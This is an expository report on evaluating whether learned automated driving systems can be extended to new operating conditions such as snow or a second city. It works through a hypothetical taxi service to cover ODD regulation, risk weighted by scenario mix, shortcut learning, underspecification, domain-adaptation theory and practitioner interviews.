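# Evaluating whether learned automated driving systems can be extended to new operating conditions

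## What it means to extend a driving system to new conditions

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, including steering, braking, watching the road and deciding when to overtake. Developers design each system for certain conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and weather, and authorities approve it for those conditions only. Eventually the operator wants to use the system in new conditions, and someone has to judge whether it can be extended, how much work that will take, and whether the work will break anything that already works. This judgement is hardest for systems that learned to drive from data, because good results in familiar conditions may depend on patterns that do not hold elsewhere.

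A hypothetical driverless taxi service is approved to drive on the streets of one city in dry weather and rain. Its operator wants to keep it running through the winter, which means driving in snow, and to open in a second city.

### The conditions a system is built for and the conditions it meets

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers designed it for. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the law under which EU authorities approve fully automated vehicles, includes in the ODD limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. In two examples from ASAM, an industry standards association, a slow shuttle's ODD may be fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's may be four-lane divided roads in dry weather.

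An ODD is specific to one system. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, a 2024 paper, points out that the ODD changes whenever the system's sensors or design change, so two taxis in the same street can have different ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a UN drafting proposal, ties the ODD more narrowly to a single feature of a system. One car might then have a motorway feature and a parking feature, each with its own ODD.

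ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying ODDs, uses the term target operational domain (TOD) for the real conditions in which people expect a system to operate. Unlike the ODD, which specifies the system, the TOD describes the world, and it is often the larger of the two. Snow falls every January in the taxi service's first city, and the approval does not cover it, so snow is already in the TOD but outside the ODD. For such cases, ISO calls for an objective boundary between the two domains and a fallback manoeuvre when the car crosses it, which may mean pulling over.

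ISO defines the TOD as a set of conditions. An evaluator also needs to know how often each condition occurs, so it is useful to include those frequencies in the TOD. Suppose a system has 1 serious incident per million kilometres on clear roads and 10 per million in snow. If 2% of the distance driven is in snow, the overall rate is 1.18 per million kilometres. In a city where 20% is in snow, the same system has a rate of 2.8.

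In the European Commission guidance *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain that when a manufacturer adds locations to the ODD, the approval must also change, which may require further tests. The manufacturer may choose how to define the ODD, but its evidence must hold for the actual places included. A taxi company therefore cannot add a second city just because it originally defined its ODD as "urban streets". For automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the operating manual to contain a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD.

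### Learned driving systems

Engineers traditionally built driving software as a chain of modules. A perception module finds the lanes, cars and pedestrians, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Each module has its own technical objective, and when the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can look for the module that went wrong. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), points out that the planner may work from a simplified or delayed summary that has lost information the cameras had, and that engineers may improve a detector's detection score without improving the driving much.

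A learned driving system is one whose behaviour comes wholly or largely from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It can be modular if its modules are trained networks. In an end-to-end model, developers train all the parts together to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Guan and colleagues stress that many end-to-end models still keep an internal map of the road or a list of nearby objects, and that they count as end-to-end because those parts are trained to improve the final driving.

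To extend a modular system to snow, engineers can retrain the perception module on snowy images and leave the planner unchanged, though they need to test the planner with the somewhat different inputs it will then receive. Further training of an end-to-end model may change its behaviour in any situation, not only in snow. In *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) judge that end-to-end designs generalize better than hand-built ones, but expect them to need extensive retraining to adapt. They base this on their own assessment rather than on measurements. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes end-to-end learning as replacing modular pipelines as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy, so the need for retraining would affect a growing share of the industry.

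### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Evaluators test a driving system in two basic ways. In an open-loop test, they replay a recorded drive and score the system's plan at each moment against the recording, usually by its distance from the path the human driver took. The plan doesn't affect the replay, so the next frame always shows the car where the human driver put it.

In a closed-loop test, whether in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road, the system's actions change what happens next. For example, if the taxi brakes on packed snow and slides a metre past the stop line, it then has to recover from being at an angle in the junction with a van approaching. An open-loop test would not produce this situation, because the system's braking would not affect the taxi's motion.

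Open-loop tests are popular because they are cheap, repeatable and use real sensor data. But Guan and colleagues note that, among other limits, these tests cannot show whether a system recovers from its own errors or whether small errors build up. A safe path can also score poorly because the human driver chose a different one, and a model can score well by mostly continuing the car's present motion and making little use of its cameras. Closed-loop simulation covers recovery and interaction, but its results may not hold on real roads. As a compromise, evaluators can work out the consequences of a plan within a real recording while the other road users move as recorded. Guan and colleagues recommend that a serious claim rest on at least one test with real recordings and one reactive closed-loop test. For snow, that seems a sensible minimum, since the look of a snowy street and the grip of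 its surface are separate problems.

### Kinds of extension

An ODD can grow in several directions:

- A new city. The taxi service's second city has the same traffic law as the first, but older and narrower streets, and trams.
- A new country. A system developed for driving on the right moves to Britain, with other signs and priority rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* lists local rules, signage and driving culture among the primary bottlenecks.
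- New weather. The service adds snow to dry weather and rain. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024), a scheme for classifying ODDs, has a separate code for wet conditions that extend to ice and snow.
- A new road type. The taxi takes the motorway to the airport.
- A higher speed. A shuttle goes from 30 to 50 km/h, and its braking distance on the same surface nearly triples.

Real extensions combine these changes. Adding motorways also means higher speeds, and adding a country means new cities. The taxi operator wants to add snow and a second city. Three kinds of weather and two cities make six combinations, of which the present approval covers two. The other four are snow in the first city and dry weather, rain and snow in the second. Good results for snow in the first city and for dry streets in the second do not show that the system can handle snow in the second, where the hills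 may be steeper or the ploughs may leave the tram tracks buried.

### Expandability, and how it differs from robustness

There is no established term for how easily a system takes on such additions. ISO's vocabulary for ODDs has no entry for it, and *Scenario-based safety assessment of AI-enhanced automated driving systems*, a leaflet from the Dutch research organisation TNO, does not define one. Fei and Krook's patent, *Computer-Implemented Method for Managing an Operational Design Domain's Expansion*, uses "ODD expansion", but this refers to the act of extending rather than how hard it is. The nearest published term is probably Ullrich and colleagues' "scalability", meaning the ability to expand efficiently across applications such as markets and vehicle types.

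This report defines expandability more narrowly, as how readily and at what cost a driving system can be extended to a larger ODD while staying safe in the old one. This excludes moving the software to a different vehicle, although an extension may well require new hardware, such as a heated sensor cover for snow.

A system's expandability depends on the new conditions. A system that can drive in new cities after a week of work may need two winters of data before it can handle snow, and a single expandability score that averaged the two would be of no use to the operator. The cost of extending a system also depends partly on the developer, because a company with a large archive of snowy driving has an advantage over one without. Cost is the part of expandability with the least published research. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis underrepresents it and that they had no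 baseline for calculating efficiency gains.

Robustness is a different property from extensibility, though the same weather can test either. The 2022 EU regulation counts fog, rain, shadows and sunlight among "operational disturbances", and the manufacturer must show that the system remains safe when they occur inside the ODD. For the taxi service, a cloudburst is such a disturbance. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian in heavy rain, it has failed in conditions its approval already covers, and the operator should fix that before considering an extension to snow. Snow is outside the ODD, so being unable to drive well in it is not a failure under the current approval, provided that the car recognises the snow and stops safely. Stopping safely is not evidence that the car could have kept driving. If another company's approval includes light snow, the same snowfall tests the robustness of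 that company's cars.

### Three claims about an extension

When a developer announces that its system "can be extended to snow", the sentence may mean any of three things:

- Readiness: the present system, unchanged, is already safe in the new conditions.
- Adaptation: the system will be safe in the new conditions after a bounded amount of further work.
- Retention: the adapted system is still safe in the old conditions.

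Readiness, adaptation and retention can each be defined in terms of risk. Let R(s, C) be the risk that system s poses in conditions C, with each condition weighted by how often it occurs, and let r(C) be the highest acceptable risk there. Call the present system s and the adapted one s′. Readiness means R(s, new) ≤ r(new). Adaptation means that developers can produce, within a stated budget, an s′ for which R(s′, new) ≤ r(new). Retention means that the same s′ also satisfies R(s′, old) ≤ r(old). A developer that shows good snow results from its March version and good rain results from its January version has not shown that any one version is fit for both.

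To test readiness, an evaluator freezes the software and runs it closed-loop in the new conditions, with enough variety to represent the new TOD and its rare events. EU law compares the system's performance with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The global regulation reported by UN News (2026) requires manufacturers to show, through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, that the system performs at least as well as a competent human driver. Human drivers also do worse in snow, so a system tested in snow should be compared with people driving in snow on similar streets. Because an average can hide poor performance in particular scenarios, the EU rules, as quoted by Ciuffo and colleagues, require both an overall target and evidence on each safety-relevant scenario. They also do not allow approval based on computer simulation alone.

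Readiness differs from zero-shot performance, which is performance in new conditions before any training on data from them. An automated taxi whose training data includes thousands of hours of test drives in snow may be ready for snow, but its good performance there would be weak evidence of how it will do in conditions that are new to it.

A lack of readiness is not always a defect, because where two countries require different behaviour, a system that drove identically in both would be wrong in one of them. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that full generalization across all environments and vehicles is "neither expected nor appropriate", and they propose training a common base model, then fine-tuning it for each country. They give the example of a defensive driving style, which can work well among cautious drivers but badly among aggressive ones.

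A claim about adaptation is a forecast, and it can be proved wrong only if the effort is bounded. Without a limit on data, training, new hardware and testing, the developer could answer any failure by saying that the system needs more work. The evaluator should therefore ask for these limits before the work begins. Evidence for the forecast can come from earlier extensions of the same system, or from a trial in which developers add data in steps and measure how quickly the errors fall. The finished s′ still has to be tested in the new conditions to determine whether that version is ready.

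To check retention, the evaluator has to rerun the old tests on the new software. The service's good record in the old conditions was earned by the previous version, so it doesn't show that the new one will do as well there. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, warn that refining a driving model on hard cases can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses general ability. A taxi retrained on snow might start to hesitate at wet junctions it used to handle well. The evaluator should compare the two versions scenario by scenario, since a gain in one can hide a loss in another. Repeating every test for every release would be very expensive, and researchers quoted in TNO's *Paving the way for safe Autonomous Driving with Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) want methods that avoid starting from scratch each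 time.

Developers can also avoid some of this by adding a second model and leaving the old one unchanged. Ullrich and colleagues mention switching models when a car crosses a border, and the taxi service could do the same when snow begins. The evidence for the dry-weather model would still apply as long as the surrounding software stays the same. Developers would then need to test the switch, because a car that switches too late is driving in snow on a model that nobody approved for snow.

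## Why good results in the old conditions may not carry over

Extending the ODD changes how often a driving system meets each situation, which an evaluator can account for by reweighting the known failure rates. It usually also adds situations in which nobody has measured the failure rate, and for a learned system, that rate is unusually hard to estimate from the known ones.

### Overall risk as a weighted sum

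Suppose an evaluator sorts everything the system meets into types of situation. If type i makes up a share pᵢ of all scenarios, and the system fails in a fraction fᵢ of them, the overall risk per scenario is

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … = Σ pᵢfᵢ

Say that 80% of the taxi service's present scenarios are dry and 20% rainy, and that the system fails in 1 of 100,000 dry scenarios and 5 of 100,000 rainy ones. Its risk per 100,000 scenarios is then

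0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8

Once the ODD includes snow, the winter mix is 50% dry, 20% rain and 30% snow, and the risk becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × f(snow) = 1.5 + 0.3 × f(snow)

The known part of the total, from dry and rainy driving, has fallen from 1.8 to 1.5, but only because snow has replaced some of the dry driving. The dry and rainy results are compatible with all three of these totals: 1.8 again if the system fails in snow as rarely as on dry roads, 3 if it fails as often as in rain, and 31.5, nearly all of it from snow, if it fails in snow 100 times per 100,000.

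Evaluators can reuse old results for a new mix by reweighting them, multiplying each scenario type's contribution by its new share divided by its old share. Here the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for dry scenarios and 0.2/0.2 = 1 for rainy ones. For snow it would be 0.3/0, which is undefined, and there are no snow results to reweight. A move to a rainier city is easier to evaluate because it requires no new driving. If 60% of scenarios there are rainy and the rest dry, the expected risk is 3.4.

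That figure assumes that the system fails as often in the new city's rain as in the old city's. But 5 in 100,000 is an average. It could come from 2 failures per 100,000 scenarios in daytime rain and 14 in night rain, with a quarter of the rainy scenarios at night. In a city where half of the rainy scenarios are at night, the same system would fail in 8 of 100,000. Sorting the scenarios into narrower types solves this problem but leaves fewer test results for each type.

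The mix of situations a car meets also depends partly on the system driving it, since a car that drifts towards the kerb will more often have to plan from near the kerb. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how end-to-end models handle turns, measured this effect for one model. Inside junctions, the model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from positions a human driver had reached, and in 12% when it drove by itself.

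The sum also gives every failure the same weight, however severe. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at Bosch, describes risk as exposure times severity, so each term should also be multiplied by the severity of the failure. The paper points out that standard training does not include severity. A rare but deadly case has little influence on the trained network unless developers give it extra weight or add more examples of it.

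### The same words, different sensor data

The types in the sum come from the ODD, which people describe in words, but a network receives pixels and laser measurements. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the distribution of conditions, such as weather and road type, from the distribution of sensor data. Two different cameras on the same street have the same distribution of conditions but different distributions of sensor data.

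The data a driving system receives can change even when the description of its operating conditions, such as "dry urban streets", remains accurate. If a taxi operator fits a heated cover over the cameras for the winter, the images may look slightly different on dry days too. The data can also change as sensors age or new kinds of road user appear. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, whose riders a detector trained on older data would generally classify as pedestrians.

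A single word can also cover very different data. "Snow" includes fresh powder in sunshine, grey slush at dusk and flakes stuck to the lens. If developers test only in sunlit powder, it would be a mistake to use the failure rate they measure as f(snow) in the sum. Listing more conditions helps up to a point, but Abrecht and colleagues argue that no ODD can describe conditions down to the pixel, because the combinations are practically infinite. They see the ODD as a guide to where developers should collect data. Recording on real streets in varied conditions picks up details that nobody thought to list.

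### Shortcuts in the training data

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. A network may recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

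Ordinary testing doesn't reveal shortcuts, because developers usually split their data at random into training and test sets, so both contain the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which a network had to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have scored well on the test by using shape, position or the number of white pixels. It used position, and when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing. Making the dataset larger doesn't reliably help, since large datasets have systematic biases too.

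*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known driving example. It describes a small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, turning rate and a driving command, but no camera images. On nuScenes, a popular set of recorded drives, the network's planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from those of the human driver. Two leading camera-based models, UniAD and VAD, had errors of 0.46 and 0.37 metres when they also received the car's motion. Blanking all the camera images barely affected VAD's planning, whereas changing the speed it received affected it a lot. The car is driving straight ahead in 74% of the nuScenes data, so continuing as before is usually right. However, the small network's plans crossed the edge of the road more often than UniAD's, 2.9% of the time compared with 1.6%.

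Newer benchmarks reward shortcuts less directly, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving. Models that also process language drive better in some closed-loop tests, but it is unclear whether the improvement comes from better scene understanding or new shortcuts in the language. *Fail2Drive* (2026) measures the failures of driving models on altered routes in simulation, and *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) measures the advantage that models gain from familiar places.

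Researchers can look for shortcuts inside a trained model. Many planners keep an internal list of nearby objects. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deletes these objects one at a time and measures how far the planned path moves. It compares the result with simple physical checks, such as whether the object is in the car's path and how soon the two could collide. If an object strongly affects the plan but could not physically matter, that suggests a shortcut. In SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, relevant road users had on average 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones, but in individual frames an irrelevant one could move the plan as far as a relevant one. Deleting the suspicious objects changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have exposed the problem.

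Guo and colleagues draw on physics because statistics from the training data are not enough. If drivers in every training city brake near a certain kind of building that always has a crossing beside it, we cannot tell from the data whether the building or the crossing made them brake. However, the method examines only what is on the planner's list. A taxi that had learned to find the lane from the colour of the asphalt would probably pass, even though it could lose the lane when snow covered the road.

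### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model may also fail in new conditions because its training data did not determine how it would behave there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. In one of their examples, infections early in an epidemic grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Both pairs fit the early case counts, but in the standard model infections peak at 30% of the population with the first pair and less than 5% with the second.

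Neural networks that perform almost equally well on familiar kinds of images can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. For copies of a larger classifier trained on far more data, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with reduced contrast. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

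If a shortcut is the best way to fit the training data, every retrained copy will probably learn it, so developers have to change the data. With underspecification, only some copies work in the new conditions, and developers can't tell which ones from an ordinary test. For the taxi service, good snow results for one trained version are therefore weak evidence about another, even if developers trained both in the same way and their dry-weather scores are identical.

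Those experiments used image classifiers. Leading driving models show a similar pattern, although they differ in design and training data as well as random seed. Four of the models that Gao and colleagues tested score between 88.6 and 91.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded scenes or from views close to them. The four models also drove through turns in three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings. WA-JEPA, which has the highest NAVSIM score of the four, passed 68% of the turns in one simulator and 9% in another, where the model with the lowest NAVSIM score passed 54%. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the turns.

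Part of that gap comes from scoring a plan instead of letting the model drive, but familiarity with the simulator seems to matter too. For five of the seven models in the study, the developers had used one of the three simulators for training or for reporting results. Each of these models passed its largest share of turns in that simulator, 64% on average, compared with 36% in the other two simulators.

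*ControlledShifts* (2026) tested trajectory predictors, which forecast where other road users will go. Their performance fell by less than 1% on average when the unseen scenes resembled the training data, but fell significantly when the researchers deliberately made the scenes different. The size of the drop also depended on the measure. Of all the shifts tested, the one towards more safety-critical scenes increased the error in forecast end points least and the collision rate most, so an evaluator who looked only at distance errors would have judged it the mildest.

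### Missing specifications and retraining

If a hand-written planner contains the rule "stay 1.5 metres from the lane marking", an engineer can see without testing it that the rule will fail when snow covers the marking. A learned planner may depend on the marking just as much, but it has no written rule that would show this to the engineer.

Abrecht and colleagues explain that developers use neural networks partly because they suit problems that nobody can specify in detail. Developers choose the data, the network's design and the measure of error that training reduces, and the network's properties follow from these choices. What the developers intended, what they wrote down and what the network does can therefore all differ. Because people cannot follow how the network reaches its output, they evaluate it mostly through statistical tests of its behaviour. These tests also rely on sampled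 data, so they can miss the same cases that the training data missed. Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour could in principle fill some of this gap, but Guan and colleagues find that proof methods for end-to-end driving are far less developed than benchmark testing, and that benchmark results dominate the public evidence on safety.

With hand-written software, an engineer can add a rule that applies only when the car detects snow. Retraining a network on snow can also change how it behaves in other weather, because it uses many of the same internal numbers in all conditions. Abrecht and colleagues note that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on others. They also cite evidence that training a network to resist malicious inputs can make it worse on normal ones. Even if the retrained network performs as well as before on familiar data, it may behave differently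 on other data, because many different models can fit the familiar data equally well.

In terms of the earlier sum, the retrained taxi's risk is

0.5 × f′(dry) + 0.2 × f′(rain) + 0.3 × f′(snow)

where f′ is the failure rate of the new version. Before retraining, one of the three rates was unknown. Now all three are, until someone has retested the dry and rainy scenarios.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

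Learning theory offers a partial answer to how far results can carry over. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h that gives yes-or-no answers. It learned from a source domain S, such as dry streets, and now has to work in a target domain T, such as snow. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user chooses, its error in the target domain satisfies

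ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D(S, T) + 4√[(2V log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

- ε_S(h) is the classifier's error in the source domain, which the old tests measure.
- D(S, T) is the distance between the two domains as this type of classifier sees them. Take any two classifiers of the type, and compare how often they disagree in S with how often they disagree in T. D is twice the largest such difference, so it lies between 0 and 2. Estimating it requires examples from both domains but no correct answers.
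- The square root allows for estimating D from only m examples from each domain. V measures how flexible the type of classifier is. The term shrinks as m grows, though for a large network V is enormous.
- λ is the lowest combined error, in S and T together, that any single classifier of this type can achieve.

The last term, λ, is hard to estimate because it depends on how well a classifier does in the target domain, and measuring that requires the correct answers there. Unlabelled footage of snowy streets helps estimate D because it shows what snow looks like, but it doesn't show whether a particular gap in the traffic is long enough on ice. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not have needed to adapt a source classifier.

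λ can be large even when D is zero. Imagine two countries whose junctions look identical, but one allows drivers to turn right on red and the other forbids it. If such junctions make up 10% of the examples in both, no classifier that sees only the image can be right in both countries. Its two errors must add up to at least 10%, so λ is at least 0.1. Telling the classifier which country it is in would remove the conflict. For snow there is some reason for optimism about λ, since human drivers manage both dry and snowy roads, but a person can feel the tyres slip and a camera can't.

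In practice the bound is too loose to certify anything. A classifier can tell a snowy street from a dry one almost every time, which alone brings D close to 2. The bound includes half of D, so it then allows an error of about 100%, even if the system would drive well. When Ben-David and colleagues tried their theory on product reviews, they had too little data for meaningful numerical bounds, but their estimate of distance correlated well with the accuracy classifiers lost when moved from one type of product to another. They ignored λ, reasoning that words of praise mean much the same in reviews of books and of kitchenware.

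The theorem also covers only single answers to independent examples, whereas a driving system's actions affect what it sees next. It helps an evaluator mainly by separating the things that have to go right. Low error in the old conditions is only one of them. The reweighting described earlier implicitly assumes another, that the right answer to a given input stays the same. The bound does not make that assumption and includes the term λ instead.

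### What practitioners report

For a study of how companies test automated driving systems, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Belgium, Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Sweden. They included testers, engineers and managers, with between 2 and 12 years of experience in automated driving, and most worked for large vehicle manufacturers. The researchers identified 13 challenges in four areas:

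- Scenarios: incomplete coverage, doubtful realism of generated scenarios, and databases that lack the variety of real traffic.
- Fidelity: the gap between simulation and reality, the difficulty of testing perception, and differences between a model in development and the same model in the vehicle.
- Running the tests: unstable systems, failures that testers cannot reproduce, trouble retrieving data, and limited time and equipment.
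- Judging the evidence: unclear acceptance criteria, weak safety arguments for learned systems, and a lack of public benchmarks for comparing companies.

Three of these especially affect learned systems. Incomplete coverage is a greater problem for them because they may behave differently in conditions that development and testing did not represent. One engineer said that a model's behaviour may change after developers convert and compress it to run on the vehicle's computer, so the version on the test bench may not behave exactly like the version on the road. Two others found established safety methods harder to apply to complex AI, particularly when they have to justify their choice of scenarios or the behaviour of a model that is hard to interpret. The participants had practical ways to add scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but no generally effective way to set acceptance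 criteria or construct safety arguments.

The study included only nine people, too few to represent an industry, and seven of them were already contacts of the research team. The researchers relied on what these people said and did not observe any testing. The study is therefore better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

### How much of this is special to learned systems

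Most of the 13 challenges would arise in testing any driving system, whether or not it uses AI. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, a position paper whose authors include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that research and standards divide problems too strictly into those that involve AI and those that don't. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open environment, because developers cannot foresee every situation on public roads, however they build the system.

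One example is a pedestrian about to step out from between parked cars. If nobody specified that hidden areas may contain people, a hand-written system will drive past too fast, and a learned one may too. Both systems have the same omission, but fixing the learned one requires training data with labelled hidden areas. Developers can make similar omissions when preparing a system for snow. Ploughs leave banks of snow beside crossings, and a developer who did not consider that a child might be standing behind one will have a problem with either kind of system.

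Nolte and colleagues still regard some risks as specific to AI. Developers have to show that the training data is adequate, they cannot inspect a network as they would an ordinary design, and a slight change in a network's input can greatly change its output. It is also unclear how a network's accuracy score relates to the safety of the whole car. Abrecht and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They treat the open world and the difficulty of evaluation as concerns for any driving component, and data and the characteristics of neural networks as specific to deep learning.

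There is also evidence that driving software in general can violate the assumptions behind testing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an autopilot that passes a hard test also passes an easier version of it, and whether one that completes a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the eight openly available autopilots tested did not satisfy these properties. The paper traces the problem to how an autopilot chooses between possible manoeuvres, which hand-written code can also get wrong. If passing a test in heavy traffic does not guarantee passing it in light traffic, it is even riskier to assume that good results in familiar conditions will carry over to snow.

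Nolte and colleagues seem right about the source of the unknown term in the sum, since f(snow) is unmeasured for any system that has never driven in snow. That rate may turn out to be low, as Ullrich and colleagues' optimism about end-to-end designs would suggest. Against that optimism, Gao and colleagues cite a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical events. A rule-based planner succeeded in 81% of cases and the best of 20 learned planners in 62%, but the test did not involve moving to a new ODD.

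Before testing, an evaluator can work out less about how a learned system will handle new conditions than about how a hand-written one will. With a hand-written planner, the evaluator can go through the rules, list the ones that snow would break and test those first, though the list will be incomplete if the planner depends on a learned perception module, as many do. The evaluator can't make such a list for an end-to-end model and has to guess which differences between dry and snowy streets might affect its driving.

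## Describing what changes between the old and the new conditions

The evaluator first writes down how the old and new conditions differ. This means describing both in the same vocabulary, listing the differences, marking which earlier safety analyses and tests each one affects, and deciding where to run the new tests.

### One vocabulary for both domains

If the old approval covers "ordinary weather" and the operator applies to add "winter conditions", nobody can work out exactly what the operator is adding. ISO's standard offers a shared vocabulary arranged as a tree. Its three main branches are scenery (things that stay in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Each branch divides further. For example, the part of scenery that a car can drive on has entries for its type, geometry,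 lanes, signs, edge and surface. Snowbanks are one of the listed kinds of edge.

In this system, a general term includes everything below it in the tree, so an operator that adds "snowfall" without a limit also adds blizzards. ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, under 2.5 mm per hour, and requires its ODD to state that limit. Naming a zone also includes everything inside it, including any tram lanes, unless the ODD excludes them. Entries can depend on each other. For example, a system may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

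Users may add entries if they justify them, put them in the right place in the tree and say how to measure them. Snow may require a new entry for lane markings, for which ISO's examples are clear, blurred, absent and temporary. Markings under snow look absent to a camera, but local drivers may remember where they are and keep to them, so the evaluator could add "hidden by snow".

OpenODD, a standard that ASAM released in April 2025, turns such descriptions into files that software can read, for example structured text or spreadsheets. One intended use, according to an earlier ASAM concept paper, is comparing two versions of an ODD to find which scenarios the new version adds or removes. The paper also distinguishes two ways to read an ODD, a permissive mode in which anything the ODD does not mention is inside it and a restrictive mode in which anything unmentioned is outside. Restrictive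 mode is safer for an extension because if everyone forgets to mention snowbanks, the car is not approved to drive beside them.

Software can also check whether a particular situation lies inside an ODD. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) gives the example of a parking assistant that works in spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve, but not where a puddle or snow covers a space on the hard shoulder. The tool translates these rules into logic and correctly rejects a snowy 13-metre space on the shoulder. It would accept the same space without snow, or a snowy space away from the road, so a plain list of allowed and forbidden conditions could not express this ODD.

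### The differences for snow

The table below is a simplified comparison for adding snow in the taxi service's first city, with invented values.

| Attribute | Present ODD | Proposed ODD | Earlier work to reopen | Where to start testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall | None | Up to an agreed rate | Pedestrian detection in poor visibility | Recordings, then road |
| Surface | Dry, wet | Also loose and packed snow | All braking and skidding tests | Test track |
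| Lane markings | Clear, blurred | Also hidden by snow | Lane-keeping tests | Simulation, then road |
| Road edge | Kerb | Also snowbanks | Analysis of hidden pedestrians | Simulation, then track with dummies |
| Temperature | Above 0 °C | Down to −15 °C | Sensor and battery tests | Climate chamber |
| Top speed | 50 km/h | 50 km/h, or 30 km/h on snow | Analysis of being hit from behind | Simulation |
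| Light | Day, night | Day, night | Weighting of night results | No new condition |

The operator asked for one new kind of weather, but six rows have changed. The last row has the same entries as before, but more trips will be in the dark because the service will now run through the winter. The second city needs its own comparison, with rows for trams, narrow streets and steep hills.

One such table may not suit everyone. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research, and concluded that a single ODD description cannot serve all engineering uses. A city council may want half a page, while a test engineer needs the snowfall rate in millimetres per hour, and someone has to keep the two versions consistent.

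### Finding the earlier work that each difference affects

Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025), an article from a German software engineering institute, describes three situations that call for managing changes to an ODD:

- Gradual expansion. A company starts with a small ODD to limit the initial risk and adds to it over time, as the taxi operator is doing with snow.
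- A new area. A system with a safety case for Japan moves to Europe, where much is the same but some things are new. The taxi service's second city is a smaller move of this kind.
- A new field of use. A vehicle built to carry goods inside warehouses starts taking them to another warehouse by public road. Road rules now apply instead of machinery rules, so even the required documents differ.

In all three situations, the company has paid for an expensive safety analysis and wants to redo as little of it as possible. Fraunhofer IESE's method is to build a model of the environment and link each element to the hazard analyses and safety requirements that depend on it. When the ODD changes, a program follows the links and lists the analyses and requirements that need attention. The model also groups elements under abstract concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", so that engineers can compare environments.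 Passengers stepping off a tram in the second city would come under that concept, so engineers could start from their existing analysis of pedestrians.

The method seems sensible, but the article, which also advertises the institute's services, gives no figures for the work saved. Hillen and colleagues, several of them from the same institute, found a general lack of methods for managing ODD changes. The program can find only links that somebody recorded. If no engineer noted that the pedestrian analysis assumes a clear view of the pavement, the program will not flag that analysis when someone adds snowbanks to the ODD. The links also don't show which behaviour will change when developers retrain a learned system, so the evaluator still has to rerun the dry-weather tests.

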